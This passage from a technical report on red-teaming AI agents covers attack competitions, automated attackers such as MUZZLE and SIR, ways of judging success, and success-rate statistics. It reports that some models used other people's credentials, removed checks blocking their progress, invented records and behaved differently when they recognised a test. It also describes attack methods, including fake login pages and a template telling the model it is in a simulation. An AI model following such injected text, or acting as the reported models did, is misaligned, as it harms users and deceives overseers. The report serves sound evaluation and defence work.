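GPT-4o adopted hostile goals most often but completed them least often. It frequently returned to the user's task partway through, especially when the attacker wanted it to delete something, which is useful resistance. On the repository site, it adopted the goal of installing an eavesdropping connection in four of five runs but never succeeded, apparently because the task required filling in a long form with many steps. This failure is less reassuring because a more capable model might complete the form. As with the failed thefts in RedTeamCUA, testers need to record whether the agent abandoned the hostile goal or got stuck pursuing it.

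### What specialists and competitions find

Specialists are most useful when nobody yet knows which steps will make up the attack. In Microsoft's data extraction, someone had to recognize that a list of functions could become the basis of a script. Microsoft's team argues that people are still needed to design attacks on whole systems, decide which risks deserve attention and define new kinds of harm. This is plausible, but it rests on the team's experience rather than a controlled comparison with software. The main limit is labour. By October 2024 the team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products, and it found that manual testing alone could no longer keep up.

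Public competitions bring in many more people. Gray Swan, an American AI security company, ran two large ones with the UK AI Security Institute and several of the companies whose models were attacked. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on the first, a general competition for attacks on agents held in March and April 2025. Dziemian and colleagues report on the second, which was limited to indirect prompt injection.

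| | Agent competition (Zou and colleagues) | Indirect-injection competition (Dziemian and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | about 3.2% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Zou and colleagues give a much higher average success rate of 12.7%, because they divide successes by user sessions, and one session can contain many attempts. Measured per session, indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks through the chat 5.7%, but participants chose which attacks to try, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two methods. Participants eventually made every model violate its rules in every scenario. When the organizers reused 4,700 of the best attacks, they made models violate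 their rules with a single query in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and within ten queries in nearly all scenarios for most models.

The indirect-injection competition set a harder goal. In 32 of its 41 scenarios, the agent had to take a harmful action and also give the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. The judges checked only the action in seven others and only the answer in two. Attack success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the eight scenarios that involved computer use, Gemini 2.5 Pro was especially weak, at 16.2%, and Opus 4.5 was weaker than with text tools, at 1.1% compared with 0.6%. The organizers have since tested newer models in further rounds, so these figures are a poor guide to today's products.

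The competition tested only a short part of an attack chain. Gray Swan wrote the conversation up to the point of attack, and participants supplied one piece of hostile text. The agent could then call several tools, but the attacker couldn't respond to what it did. Dziemian and colleagues also showed participants the whole conversation and the exact action they had to cause, which a real attacker would seldom know. They call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, but the rates aren't an upper bound for chains that unfold over several turns.

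A high count of successful attacks can also hide repetition. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one participant. Each told the model that it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. This template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three other widely effective templates also came from one person each. The 2025 competition paid partly for the total number of successes, which gave participants a good reason to reuse whatever worked. Repeating an attack helps show how far a weakness extends, but it is much less informative than trying the same number of different attacks.

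The attempts varied more in wording than in method. Dziemian and colleagues sorted them into 27 strategies, such as inventing the model's reasoning or promising it a reward. *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt injection attacks, points out that nearly all 27 concern how to write the injection. This is because the competition's organizers had already chosen where the text would appear and what it should achieve. In a real exercise, finding an entry point and a useful permission may be the hardest part.

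The attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A red team with little time should start with attacks that have defeated a strong model, but expect some to fail at first. Many didn't work reliably when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them against the model each had originally broken.

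In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its competition platform. The first event offered $300,000 for indirect prompt injections, with new scenarios each week until 2 November, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the targets were agents in the software that customers use, and calls the event the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far. That description comes from a sponsor, but the choice of targets does address a weakness of competitions that supply a prepared conversation.

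More realistic targets also demand more of participants. The best attacker on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at persuading models to break their rules. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacks on agents take much more technical skill to set up, and that fewer people are now able and willing to make them. The company has added training for beginners. Its rules require a person to direct each agent in the tests, and it bars anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves. This is sensible after the escapes earlier in the year, though it limits how much a participant can leave running unattended.

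### What software adds

Software can repeat an attack thousands of times with small changes, which would be tedious by hand. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit, provides collections of harmful requests, converters that disguise them, automated attack strategies and programs that score the answers. It can handle text, images, audio and video. NVIDIA's garak is closer to a vulnerability scanner. It sends a model a large set of prepared probes and runs detectors on the answers to find known kinds of failure. A person has to choose and configure the tests for both tools.

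In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) present an agent that automates this work. Their company, Dreadnode, sells security tools for AI. A tester describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent selects attacks, runs them and writes up the results. In a demonstration against Meta's Llama 4 Scout, the tester wrote no code, and the agent ran 674 attacks covering 68 harmful goals in about three hours, sending the model 7,727 trial prompts.

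The speed is impressive, but the reported success rate of 85% gives a less accurate impression than the rate of full jailbreaks, which was 59.5% (401 of 674 attacks). Another 20 attacks worked partially. The 85% appears to come from dividing 573 "findings" by the 674 attacks. Since only 421 attacks worked even partially, at least 152 of those findings must come from attacks that the software had classified as refusals. The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the answers, so any misunderstanding of what counts as harmful could affect both.

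Dheekonda and colleagues don't compare their agent with expert testers, so their claim that it reduces weeks of work to hours remains an estimate. Their demonstration tested text jailbreaks, not chains of actions. ARMS, a research agent for vision-language models, extends the approach to images by choosing from a library of image and text attacks and recording which ones worked. Like the earlier agent, it is designed to elicit a harmful answer, so a team testing whether an agent will delete a file needs different software.

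#### MUZZLE: finding the entry point

MUZZLE first records the pages the target agent visits while doing the user's task normally. It ranks the places where an outsider could leave text by how likely the agent is to read them. It then puts a placeholder in the top-ranked place and runs the task again to capture the context in which the model will receive it. It uses this context to write and revise an instruction until the model starts to deviate from its task. Finally, it runs the whole attack. If the agent reads the instruction but doesn't follow it, MUZZLE rewrites the instruction, and if the agent never receives it, MUZZLE tries another place. One successful run took about 15 minutes.

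This procedure found entry points that a person might not have tried first. On all three sites where MUZZLE planted text, replies and comments worked better than new posts or listings. New forum posts quickly dropped out of view, while anybody could reply where the agent was already looking. MUZZLE also got around GPT-4o's resistance to disclosing passwords by presenting a fake login page as a verification step in the user's task. The agent entered the user's name and password in four of five runs.

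Syros and colleagues count 44 distinct attacks, but that number equals the total of successful runs in their main experiments, so several of the 44 pursue the same goal on the same site. They report that MUZZLE's instructions succeeded in 86.7% of repeated runs, compared with 20% for fixed templates from the WASP benchmark. However, they chose goals that MUZZLE had already achieved, which favours MUZZLE. The agents had no special defences against injection and ran on models that are now old.

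In the attacks that crossed from one site to another, people and software shared the work. MUZZLE found the wording and the place to put it, but the researchers had decided in advance that the marketplace agent should damage a database on another site. MUZZLE would not have searched for that combination if nobody on a red team had thought of it.

#### SIR: learning from failed attacks

SIR also revises its attacks, but it carries general lessons from one case to the next. It starts with 11 human-written principles, such as making a harmful action look like a prerequisite for the user's task. A language model combines a few of them into a forum comment. If the attack fails, a second step analyzes the record for the likely cause and adds a new principle to a shared library. Xiong and colleagues tested SIR on 50 forum cases from RedTeamCUA, with up to ten attempts per case. An attack counted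 as a success only if scripts that inspected the machine confirmed that the agent had completed both the attacker's goal and the user's task.

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedTeamCUA's fixed message | 16% | 4% | 0% |
| MUZZLE, rebuilt for this test | 14% | 8% | 6% |
| StepJack | 10% | 12% | 14% |
| SIR without learning | 34% | 10% | 8% |
| SIR with learning | 54% | 24% | 28% |

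The fixed message succeeded much less often against Opus 4.6 than the 50% that Liao and colleagues measured, because their end-to-end tests used the cases where attacks had worked best. SIR broke the Gemini agent in 14 of 50 cases, but a developer who tried only the fixed message would have concluded that the agent was safe. In almost all of SIR's runs, the agent finished the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

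The last two rows give the best evidence that learning helped, because SIR had ten attempts per case in both. The comparison with the fixed message is less even. Xiong and colleagues argue that repeating a fixed message would only reproduce the same attack, but an agent may respond differently to the same text on another run. MUZZLE's low rates come from a rebuilt version in an environment it wasn't designed for, so they don't show how well the original would do.

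SIR's results confirm that ten attempts are not independent draws. In the cases where it eventually succeeded, the first success came after an average of 1.2 to 3.2 attempts, depending on the agent. If every attempt in every case had had the same chance of success, the average would have been about five. Evidently, some cases took very few attempts, while in others all ten failed. Another ten attempts at those others might well fail too.

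Lessons SIR learned from one model also helped it attack others. A principle learned from Opus 4.6 raised its success against Gemini from 8% to 18% without further learning. In a separate test on 50 new cases with a user task that was new to SIR, its library raised success from 28% to 48% against Opus 4.6, from 12% to 20% against Opus 4.8 and from 6% to 26% against Gemini. With 50 cases the smaller gains are uncertain, but success rose against all three models.

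During learning, SIR receives screenshots, a record of the agent's actions and whatever reasoning the model shows to the application. A stranger posting on a forum wouldn't normally have this information, but they could buy access to a similar agent, practise on it privately and then post only the finished comment. SIR is therefore a reasonable imitation of a patient attacker, but not of one who posts a comment without practising first.

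#### When the attacking model refuses

A model used as an automated attacker may refuse to write an attack, even for an authorized red team, because it has learned to refuse harmful requests. If it refuses half the assignments, half the attacks never take place, and the target seems safer than it is. Microsoft's team avoids this by running PyRIT with "uncensored" versions of powerful models such as GPT-4. Most outside testers can't obtain such versions and may have to use a more compliant model that is worse at planning. They should at least count the attacker's refusals separately from the target's.

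Automated attackers also repeat themselves. SIR removes near-duplicate principles from its library, but against both Claude models its attacker most often chose the same three starting principles, combining a claim of authority, text that blended in with the page and a harmful action presented as a prerequisite. Running such a system for longer may produce more attacks of the same type when the team needs a different type.

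### Dividing the work

For the trading application, specialists would first trace how a false story could lead to an order and look for routes the developer hadn't considered, such as charts in investors' posts. Software could then vary the stories, shares and images at each step and record where each attempt failed. Outside attackers would be most useful after the developer had fixed the problems found in these tests, because they wouldn't share the team's assumptions about which attacks are plausible.

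Fewer outsiders can take part when the product is unreleased. The public Gray Swan platform offers only models with their safeguards in place, but the company also runs private competitions in which vetted participants sign confidentiality agreements. A bank could use a similar arrangement to test a copy of its application that contains invented accounts. It should pay for new routes through the system as well as for the number of successes, because otherwise participants may submit the same fake takeover rumour repeatedly.

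## Deciding whether an attack succeeded and what the rate means

A competition that pays for successful attacks needs a rule for deciding which ones succeeded, as does a developer checking whether a fix worked. The team should write the rule before testing starts, because testers who have spent a week on an attack may be tempted to count a near miss. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, similarly ask researchers to know in advance what would count as a breach and how they will measure it.

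### Judging a single attack

When an attack is meant to change something on a computer, testers can compare the environment before and after. If the goal was to delete a file, a script checks whether the file is still there. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for computer-use agents, notes that many outcomes of computer use can be verified this way. The result doesn't depend on which steps the agent took or what it wrote. Liao and colleagues preferred scripts to a model judge in RedTeamCUA partly because an injected instruction that hijacks the agent can also mislead the judge when it reads the record afterwards.

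Scripts miss any harm their authors didn't anticipate, such as a file copied to a public folder when the script checks only for deletion. They can also raise false alarms if the user's own task changes the same file, or if an earlier test left something behind.

Testers can detect theft by planting unique strings in the sandbox's fake secrets and checking whether any of them leave the system. An exact match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but the search must exclude warnings in which the agent quotes the string to its own user. Missed thefts are a bigger problem, because an agent may summarize the secret document, translate it or send a screenshot of it, and a text search will not find any of these. Testers of a multimodal system therefore have to search outgoing pictures and recordings too.

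Neither check works when the harm lies in the meaning of an answer, as in most jailbreaks. Someone has to read the answer, and even careful readers disagree. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), three experts labelled possible jailbreaks with 95% agreement. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), a study of multi-turn jailbreaks, agreement between annotators had a kappa of 0.73. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, so it can't be compared directly with the 95% figure.

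*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, which sells red teaming, tries to keep a model's response from biasing graders' judgment of the request. Graders score the request before they see the response, because the same request looks more malicious when the response is dangerous than when it is harmless. They then score how much closer the whole conversation brought the user to causing harm, so three partial answers that add up to a working tool count as the tool.

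#### Models as judges

Human review is too slow for thousands of attacks, so most teams have a language model judge the answers. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, GPT-4 agreed with experts 88% of the time, and three open-source judges did so about 80% of the time. These rates don't show which kinds of errors a judge makes. One of the three wrongly flagged 23% of harmless answers, while another judge missed 74% of the jailbreaks.

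*ATTCK-R* compared three newer judges with human labels on 279 conversations, using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that were violations with the share of violations that the judge flagged. GPT-OSS-20B scored 86%, GPT-4o-mini 66% and Qwen-3-8B 62%.

The harshest audit of safety judges, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), collected 6,642 human labels on answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four specialized judges averaged less than 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Having the judges vote didn't solve the problem, because they were almost unanimously wrong on some requests.

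These results apply only to difficult cases, because people labelled an answer only if another automatic judge had already flagged it as harmful. This removed the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. But errors in difficult cases can greatly inflate a success rate. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers (22%) harmful, although its text mistakenly gives 22% as the share that were harmless.

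A judge's false alarms inflate the measured success rate most for attacks that make many attempts. One method in the audit, Best-of-N, made up to 10,000 attempts per request and counted as successful if the judge flagged any answer. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of the attacks tested but the lowest after correction for false alarms. The audit recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

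An attacker can also target the judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that text computed to manipulate a judge could substantially inflate its scores, and that resistance depended heavily on the judge's model and instructions. A red team should therefore use scripts to check for success wherever the harm leaves a trace on the machine. Where it needs a model judge, people should check a random sample of the judge's verdicts, including those on answers it did not flag.

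### One system, several success rates

If a team tries each of *N* test cases *k* times, the success rate per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by *N* × *k*. The success rate per test case is the number of cases with at least one success divided by *N*. The second rate depends on *k*, so testers also call it the success rate after *k* attempts, and it means little if they don't report *k*. With one attempt per case, the two rates are the same.

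The system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model before release in July 2026, gives both figures. Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, made 200 attempts at each scenario. These results are for models without additional safeguards:

| Model and setting | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding, without extended thinking | 17.44% | 38 of 40 (95%) |
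| Opus 4.8, coding, with extended thinking | 7.03% | 23 of 40 (58%) |
| Opus 4.8, computer use, with extended thinking | 7.14% | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Opus 5, coding, with extended thinking | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) |
| Opus 5, computer use, with extended thinking | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7%) |

The last two rows have almost the same rate per attempt but represent different problems. In computer use, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, all in one scenario. Attacks in that scenario succeeded about once in every 13 attempts, and attacks in the other 13 scenarios never succeeded. In coding, about 45 successes came from 13 scenarios. A developer could investigate the single computer-use scenario in detail, but would need a more general remedy for coding.

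A developer may also want to know how reliably an attack works. In RedTeamCUA, 66% of cases succeeded against GPT-4o in at least one of three runs, but only 42% succeeded in all three. For Operator with its checks on, the corresponding rates were 7.6% and 0.1%, so almost none of the cases that succeeded did so every time. The rate of succeeding at least once matters more to a victim, because the attacker may need to succeed only once. The rate of succeeding in all three runs shows how many attacks a developer can easily reproduce.

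### When the target is only clumsy

As the failed thefts in RedTeamCUA showed, an attack can fail although the target didn't resist it. The attempt rate therefore counts every case in which the target tried to carry out the attacker's goal, whether or not it managed to. The success rate for a test case with one run can be split into three parts:

P(success) = P(reaches the attack) × P(tries, once there) × P(finishes, once it tries)

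Only the middle term measures resistance. The other two tend to rise as models improve.

Meta SecAlign, an open model trained to resist injections, shows why attempt and success rates are both useful. On RedTeamCUA's 50 high-risk cases, it tried to carry out the attacker's goal in 52% and succeeded in 32%. It also completed only 68% of the users' ordinary tasks. The same lack of skill probably caused some of its attack attempts to fail, so a more capable model with the same resistance could approach a 52% success rate.

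Attempt rates are less certain than success rates because an attempt doesn't have to change anything on the machine, so the judge must infer the agent's intention from its output. A team that uses this measure should have people check some of the verdicts, especially for agents that reveal little of their reasoning.

### What a clean run proves

Suppose a team makes 100 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate per attempt is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

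(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If an attack fails in all 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. The upper 95% confidence limit after *n* attempts without a success is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed attempts in a row.

A rate of 3% sounds low, but an attacker can also try 100 times. The chance of at least one success is then:

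1 − (1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The same number of tries that failed to reveal the weakness in testing would then usually be enough to exploit it.

Results from a small number of scenarios are just as uncertain. If the 14 computer-use scenarios were a random sample of a much larger set and one was broken, the true share of breakable scenarios could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about a third. Small differences in the rate per attempt can also be noise. Opus 5's computer-use rate without extended thinking rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when Anthropic switched on a safeguard, but the difference came from a single extra success in 2,800 attempts.

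These calculations, like the first one for the trading example, assume that attempts are independent, and published results often contradict that assumption. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent and all had the same 4.7% success rate, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The lower observed figures suggest that success was much less likely with some attacks or scenarios than with others, so more attempts at those added few successes.

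The calculation can underestimate the risk from an attacker who learns from each failure, because the chance of success may rise with every try. The 3% limit from one hundred failures by a fixed attack applies only to the attacker and conditions the team tested, so a better attack could succeed more often.

Even an adaptive test depends on what the attacker adapted to. In Anthropic's coding test, Shade had learned from attacks on earlier models before it attacked the newest ones. Opus 5's low rate there may be partly because attacks designed for its predecessors worked less well on it. In the computer-use test, Shade developed its attacks directly on the test scenarios. Anthropic describes these conditions as deliberately generous to the attacker, since real attackers rarely know the exact deployment and risk detection when they repeat attempts. The value of *k* for a product should therefore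 be the number of tries an attacker could plausibly make before being blocked. For a comment that thousands of agents will read, that number could be very large.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must measure quantities that make sense to compare, and each must measure its quantity accurately. Published comparisons often fail the first condition. In one study they examine, a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31% against the same model, but the new method used the best of 392 answers to each request, while the older one had a single answer. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

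They also tested whether repetition alone could produce harmful answers. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, without any jailbreak and with a setting that makes answers more random. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% with about 50 tries. The five-point gap is uncertain because the studies used different judges. Still, a new attack should clearly beat plain repetition to count as effective.

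Some of those 160 requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten on political activities, only one would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy if the model had complied. A high success rate on such requests may only show that a model answers ordinary questions.

The second condition often fails because of the judge. Let *a* be the true success rate, *s* the share of real successes the judge recognizes and *f* the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. The expected result is:

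measured rate = *s* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on each. On the first system, the judge marks 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed attacks as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, it marks 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed attacks as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge's errors.

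False alarms distort the measured rate even more when real successes are rare. If 1% of attacks succeed (*a* = 0.01), and the judge detects 90% of successes (*s* = 0.9) but wrongly flags 5% of failures (*f* = 0.05), the measured rate is about 6%, six times the true one. After a developer has fixed most weaknesses, most of the successes a model judge reports may therefore be false alarms.

Claude Opus 4.5's published results show how far rates can diverge for one model:

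| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public indirect-injection competition | Attempts | 0.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark (The Decoder) | Success on the first attempt | 4.7% |
| Browser test without safeguards (Anthropic) | Attacks the model encountered | 8.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark (The Decoder) | At least one success in 100 attempts | 63% |
| RedTeamCUA, selected high-risk cases (Liao and colleagues) | Test cases | 83% |

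These figures may all be correct, but they come from different attacks, settings, numbers of attempts and choices of cases, so a developer could not use the 0.5% to claim an advantage over a rival's 8%.

Comparing companies is just as difficult. VentureBeat reviewed four developers' safety documents in mid-2026. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported injection tests in four settings, some with up to 200 attempts. OpenAI gave one score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks through connectors to outside services. Meta reported on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, and Google had published no injection test for Gemini 3.

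Results can be hard to compare across models even on the same benchmark. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 gives results for several companies' models on 1,130 attacks from a Gray Swan competition. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't directly comparable because the model had been one of the competition's targets. Claude models were also tested without additional safeguards, while competitors' public services may have included some.

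Two attack success rates are most comparable when the tests use the same threat model, cases, number of attempts and scoring rule, and the attacker is equally well adapted to each target. Evaluators should also measure the judge's errors separately for each target and kind of attack. A team that only wants to prove a weakness exists doesn't need to meet these requirements, because one confirmed success is enough.

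### When the model recognizes a test

A fair comparison between two tests can still mislead if the model behaves differently in real use, which may happen if it can recognize tests. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and they commonly measure it by counting how often the possibility of being in a test appears in the model's reasoning.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its models get better with each generation at detecting when they are being evaluated. Invented data, inconsistent answers from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular action can reveal a test. A newer model may therefore recognize a test environment that seemed realistic to an earlier one.

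Models that detect a test may still behave worse in it than in real use. An OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

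Models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than whether they recognized it as a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they inferred that it was about resisting injected instructions, presumably because they treated the genuine warning as an attack. Hsu and Arnesen studied just six models and matched tests to real use only approximately, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the study is good evidence that evaluation awareness can make a system look worse as well as better.

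Results from other developers are mixed. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, while Opus 5 mentioned it less often than Sonnet 5, for reasons Anthropic could not identify. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. His review of Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, describes much higher awareness in that model, with conflicting evidence about its effect on the results.

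A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use, even though it mentioned tests less often than its predecessor did. Anthropic therefore also examines its models' internal activity. In Opus 5, this revealed cases where the model was aware of a grader but didn't mention it. Outside testers usually can't do this because they lack access to the model's internals.

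Testers can make simulations more realistic by building them from real conversations, but OpenAI warns that inconsistent tool responses can still reveal that they are simulations. OpenAI therefore also studies behaviour during training and real use, and runs auditing agents that use a lot of computing power to search for failures. According to Infobae, these audits found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and invented records without telling the user.

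A red team preparing for release has no data from real use, though it may be able to compare its results with a limited internal trial. It can also record what purpose the model seems to infer for each test and report results separately for each inferred purpose, as Hsu and Arnesen did. If the sandbox is much simpler than the internet the product will face, Wang, Knight and colleagues want testers to estimate the difference and report it. Telling the model that everything is simulated would be a poor solution, because in Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations Claude attacked real companies while assuming they were simulated.

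### What resistance costs

A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so testers also need to measure how well it does its ordinary work. They need results with the defence on and off, both with and without an attack. Comparing the runs without an attack shows how much the defence impairs everyday use. The runs under attack show whether the system still completes the user's task.

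Anthropic tests Claude Code, its programming agent, with 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate ones that touch on security, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. It runs each request ten times. Sonnet 5 looks slightly safer than Opus 5 because it refused 92.4% of the malicious requests, compared with 89.0%, but it also helped with fewer of the legitimate ones (91.6%, compared with 99.8%). According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work at the highest rate of the models tested and refused malicious requests at the lowest.

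The right balance between refusing and helping depends on who uses the product. Oathout and colleagues count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, because most people who ask for security help are developers, students and defenders. They write four versions of a request on the same topic, each riskier than the last, and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. This shows whether the model is reacting to the request or just to an alarming word.

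Filters need the same treatment, and their false alarms can outnumber real attacks. If, for example, one in 10,000 documents contained an injection and a filter wrongly blocked 1% of harmless documents, it would block about 100 harmless documents for every one it screened that contained an injection.

A defence can also reduce usefulness without any refusals, as adding the accessibility tree to the screenshots did in RedTeamCUA. For the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attack success fell from 43% to 39%, while completion of the users' tasks under attack fell from 96% to 84%. For Operator, task completion fell from 77% to 61%, and attack success rose slightly. Some of Operator's failures were caused by the test itself, because its requests for confirmation counted towards a ten-step limit. A higher limit would help testers distinguish reduced ability from running out of steps, but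 the test would cost more.

For the trading application, the team should mix true stories with the false ones. A version that ignores all takeover news would resist the fund manager's rumour, but the bank would also miss every real takeover. The team should record how often the application reacts correctly to true stories and how long any new check delays an order.

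## What these exercises find that conventional security testing misses

A success rate measures how often an attack works, not whether a cheaper test would have revealed the same weakness. Owen-Jackson, a freelance marketing writer, uses hypothetical examples instead of test results to support IBM's claim that traditional security systems are "almost certain to miss" such weaknesses. The "conventional, reactive security systems" in the article's conclusion sound like products that guard a network after release. It would be no surprise if a dedicated team found flaws that such products miss. A fairer comparison is with the code scans, fuzzing and penetration tests that a developer could run before release.

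### Instructions obeyed from an image

A model can follow instructions written in an uploaded picture even when the application's code correctly opens the file, resizes it and passes it to the encoder. Code scanners miss this weakness because it lies in the model's weights, which are numbers rather than code.

A fuzzer would probably also miss malicious instructions in an image, because it looks for crashes, and a model that follows those instructions returns a normal answer. Testers could add a judge that reads each answer, but that would turn the fuzzer into an automated red-teaming tool much like garak.

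A penetration tester could find the weakness in minutes by uploading a picture with writing on it, but only if the tester thought to try this and the rules of engagement covered the model's answers. The trade publication SC Media points out that standard penetration testing doesn't include writing hostile prompts.

Some newer scanners search for hostile instructions, but only in files that the developer already has. *SkillSecurer* (2026) compares scanners from Cisco, NVIDIA and Tencent that check agent skills, which are packages of instructions and files that extend what an agent can do. A developer can use these scanners to inspect a skill before installing it, but not to check a picture that a customer will upload next month. To score the scanners, GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether each warning matched the planted instruction. Human reviewers disagreed with it in 12 of 64 cases, though the sample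 favoured uncertain ones.

### Harm spread over several permitted actions

If an agent steals a file by opening it and uploading it to a shared folder, the file-reading and upload tools have both worked as intended. A code scan might reveal that an assistant meant only to summarize email can also send it. This is a useful warning, but it doesn't show that a stranger's message can make the assistant send email. A fuzzer would find such an attack only if it produced a persuasive message by chance.

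Penetration testers are much better prepared for this kind of flaw. They already search ordinary applications for permitted steps that add up to fraud, such as buying something with a voucher, cancelling the order and receiving a cash refund. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. A good tester would recognize that an agent can be a confused deputy, but might not know how to write text that manipulates the model.

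SC Media distinguishes the two professions more sharply, arguing that a model has no equivalent of shell access (the ability to run commands on a machine) and that attackers succeed by manipulating outputs or extracting training data. This is reasonable for a simple chatbot, but an agent with a terminal can output commands, so an attacker who controls its output has something very close to shell access.

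### Protection that differs between modalities

Owen-Jackson imagines a system that lets people log in with their voice or their face but has weak protection against fake voices. Suppose a fake passes the face check once in 1,000 tries and the voice check once in 20. An attacker will choose the voice check and succeed once in 20 tries, however good the face check is. If the system required both checks, and they failed independently, the attacker would succeed only once in 20,000 tries.

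A code review might reveal that the voice login has no check for recordings, but it couldn't show how well an existing check works. A fuzzer's random sounds would almost never resemble the right voice. A penetration tester would probably find the flaw, because testers routinely try every way to log in and attack the weakest. The example is therefore poor support for IBM's claim.

The article also describes a surveillance system that matches lip movements to a spoken passphrase. The attacker delays one of the feeds and gets in with prerecorded video or audio. Tampering with a feed requires access to it, which network penetration testers look for.

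The claim that these exercises find what conventional security testing misses is much stronger when the model itself treats typed requests differently from requests in images, as did the vision-language model that Microsoft's team jailbroke through images. A code reviewer had no missing check to notice, and only comparing the model's responses to both kinds of request could reveal the difference.

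### Failures that occur only in some runs

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* also describes how Microsoft's AI Red Team tested an image generator for gender bias. The testers wrote prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without specifying gender, sent each prompt 50 times, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. A single picture of a female secretary doesn't prove bias, so testers who judged each picture separately could pass all 50 even if the generator was strongly biased.

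Microsoft's team says that ordinary security flaws are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to grade by severity. But when a prompt produces a harmful answer, the team may not know how often the prompt will do so, why it worked or what similar prompts would do.

Conventional testers can handle this randomness by repeating each attack and reporting how often it succeeds. The danger is that they will try an attack on a model once and move on. SC Media overstates the problem when it says that the randomness makes it impossible to develop reproducible exploits by standard methods. Ordinary software also fails intermittently, for example when two processes change the same data in an unexpected order, and penetration testers are used to exploits that sometimes fail.

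### Flaws in the software that opens the file

A team that tests only the model's behaviour overlooks the ordinary software that fetches and decodes each picture, document or video.

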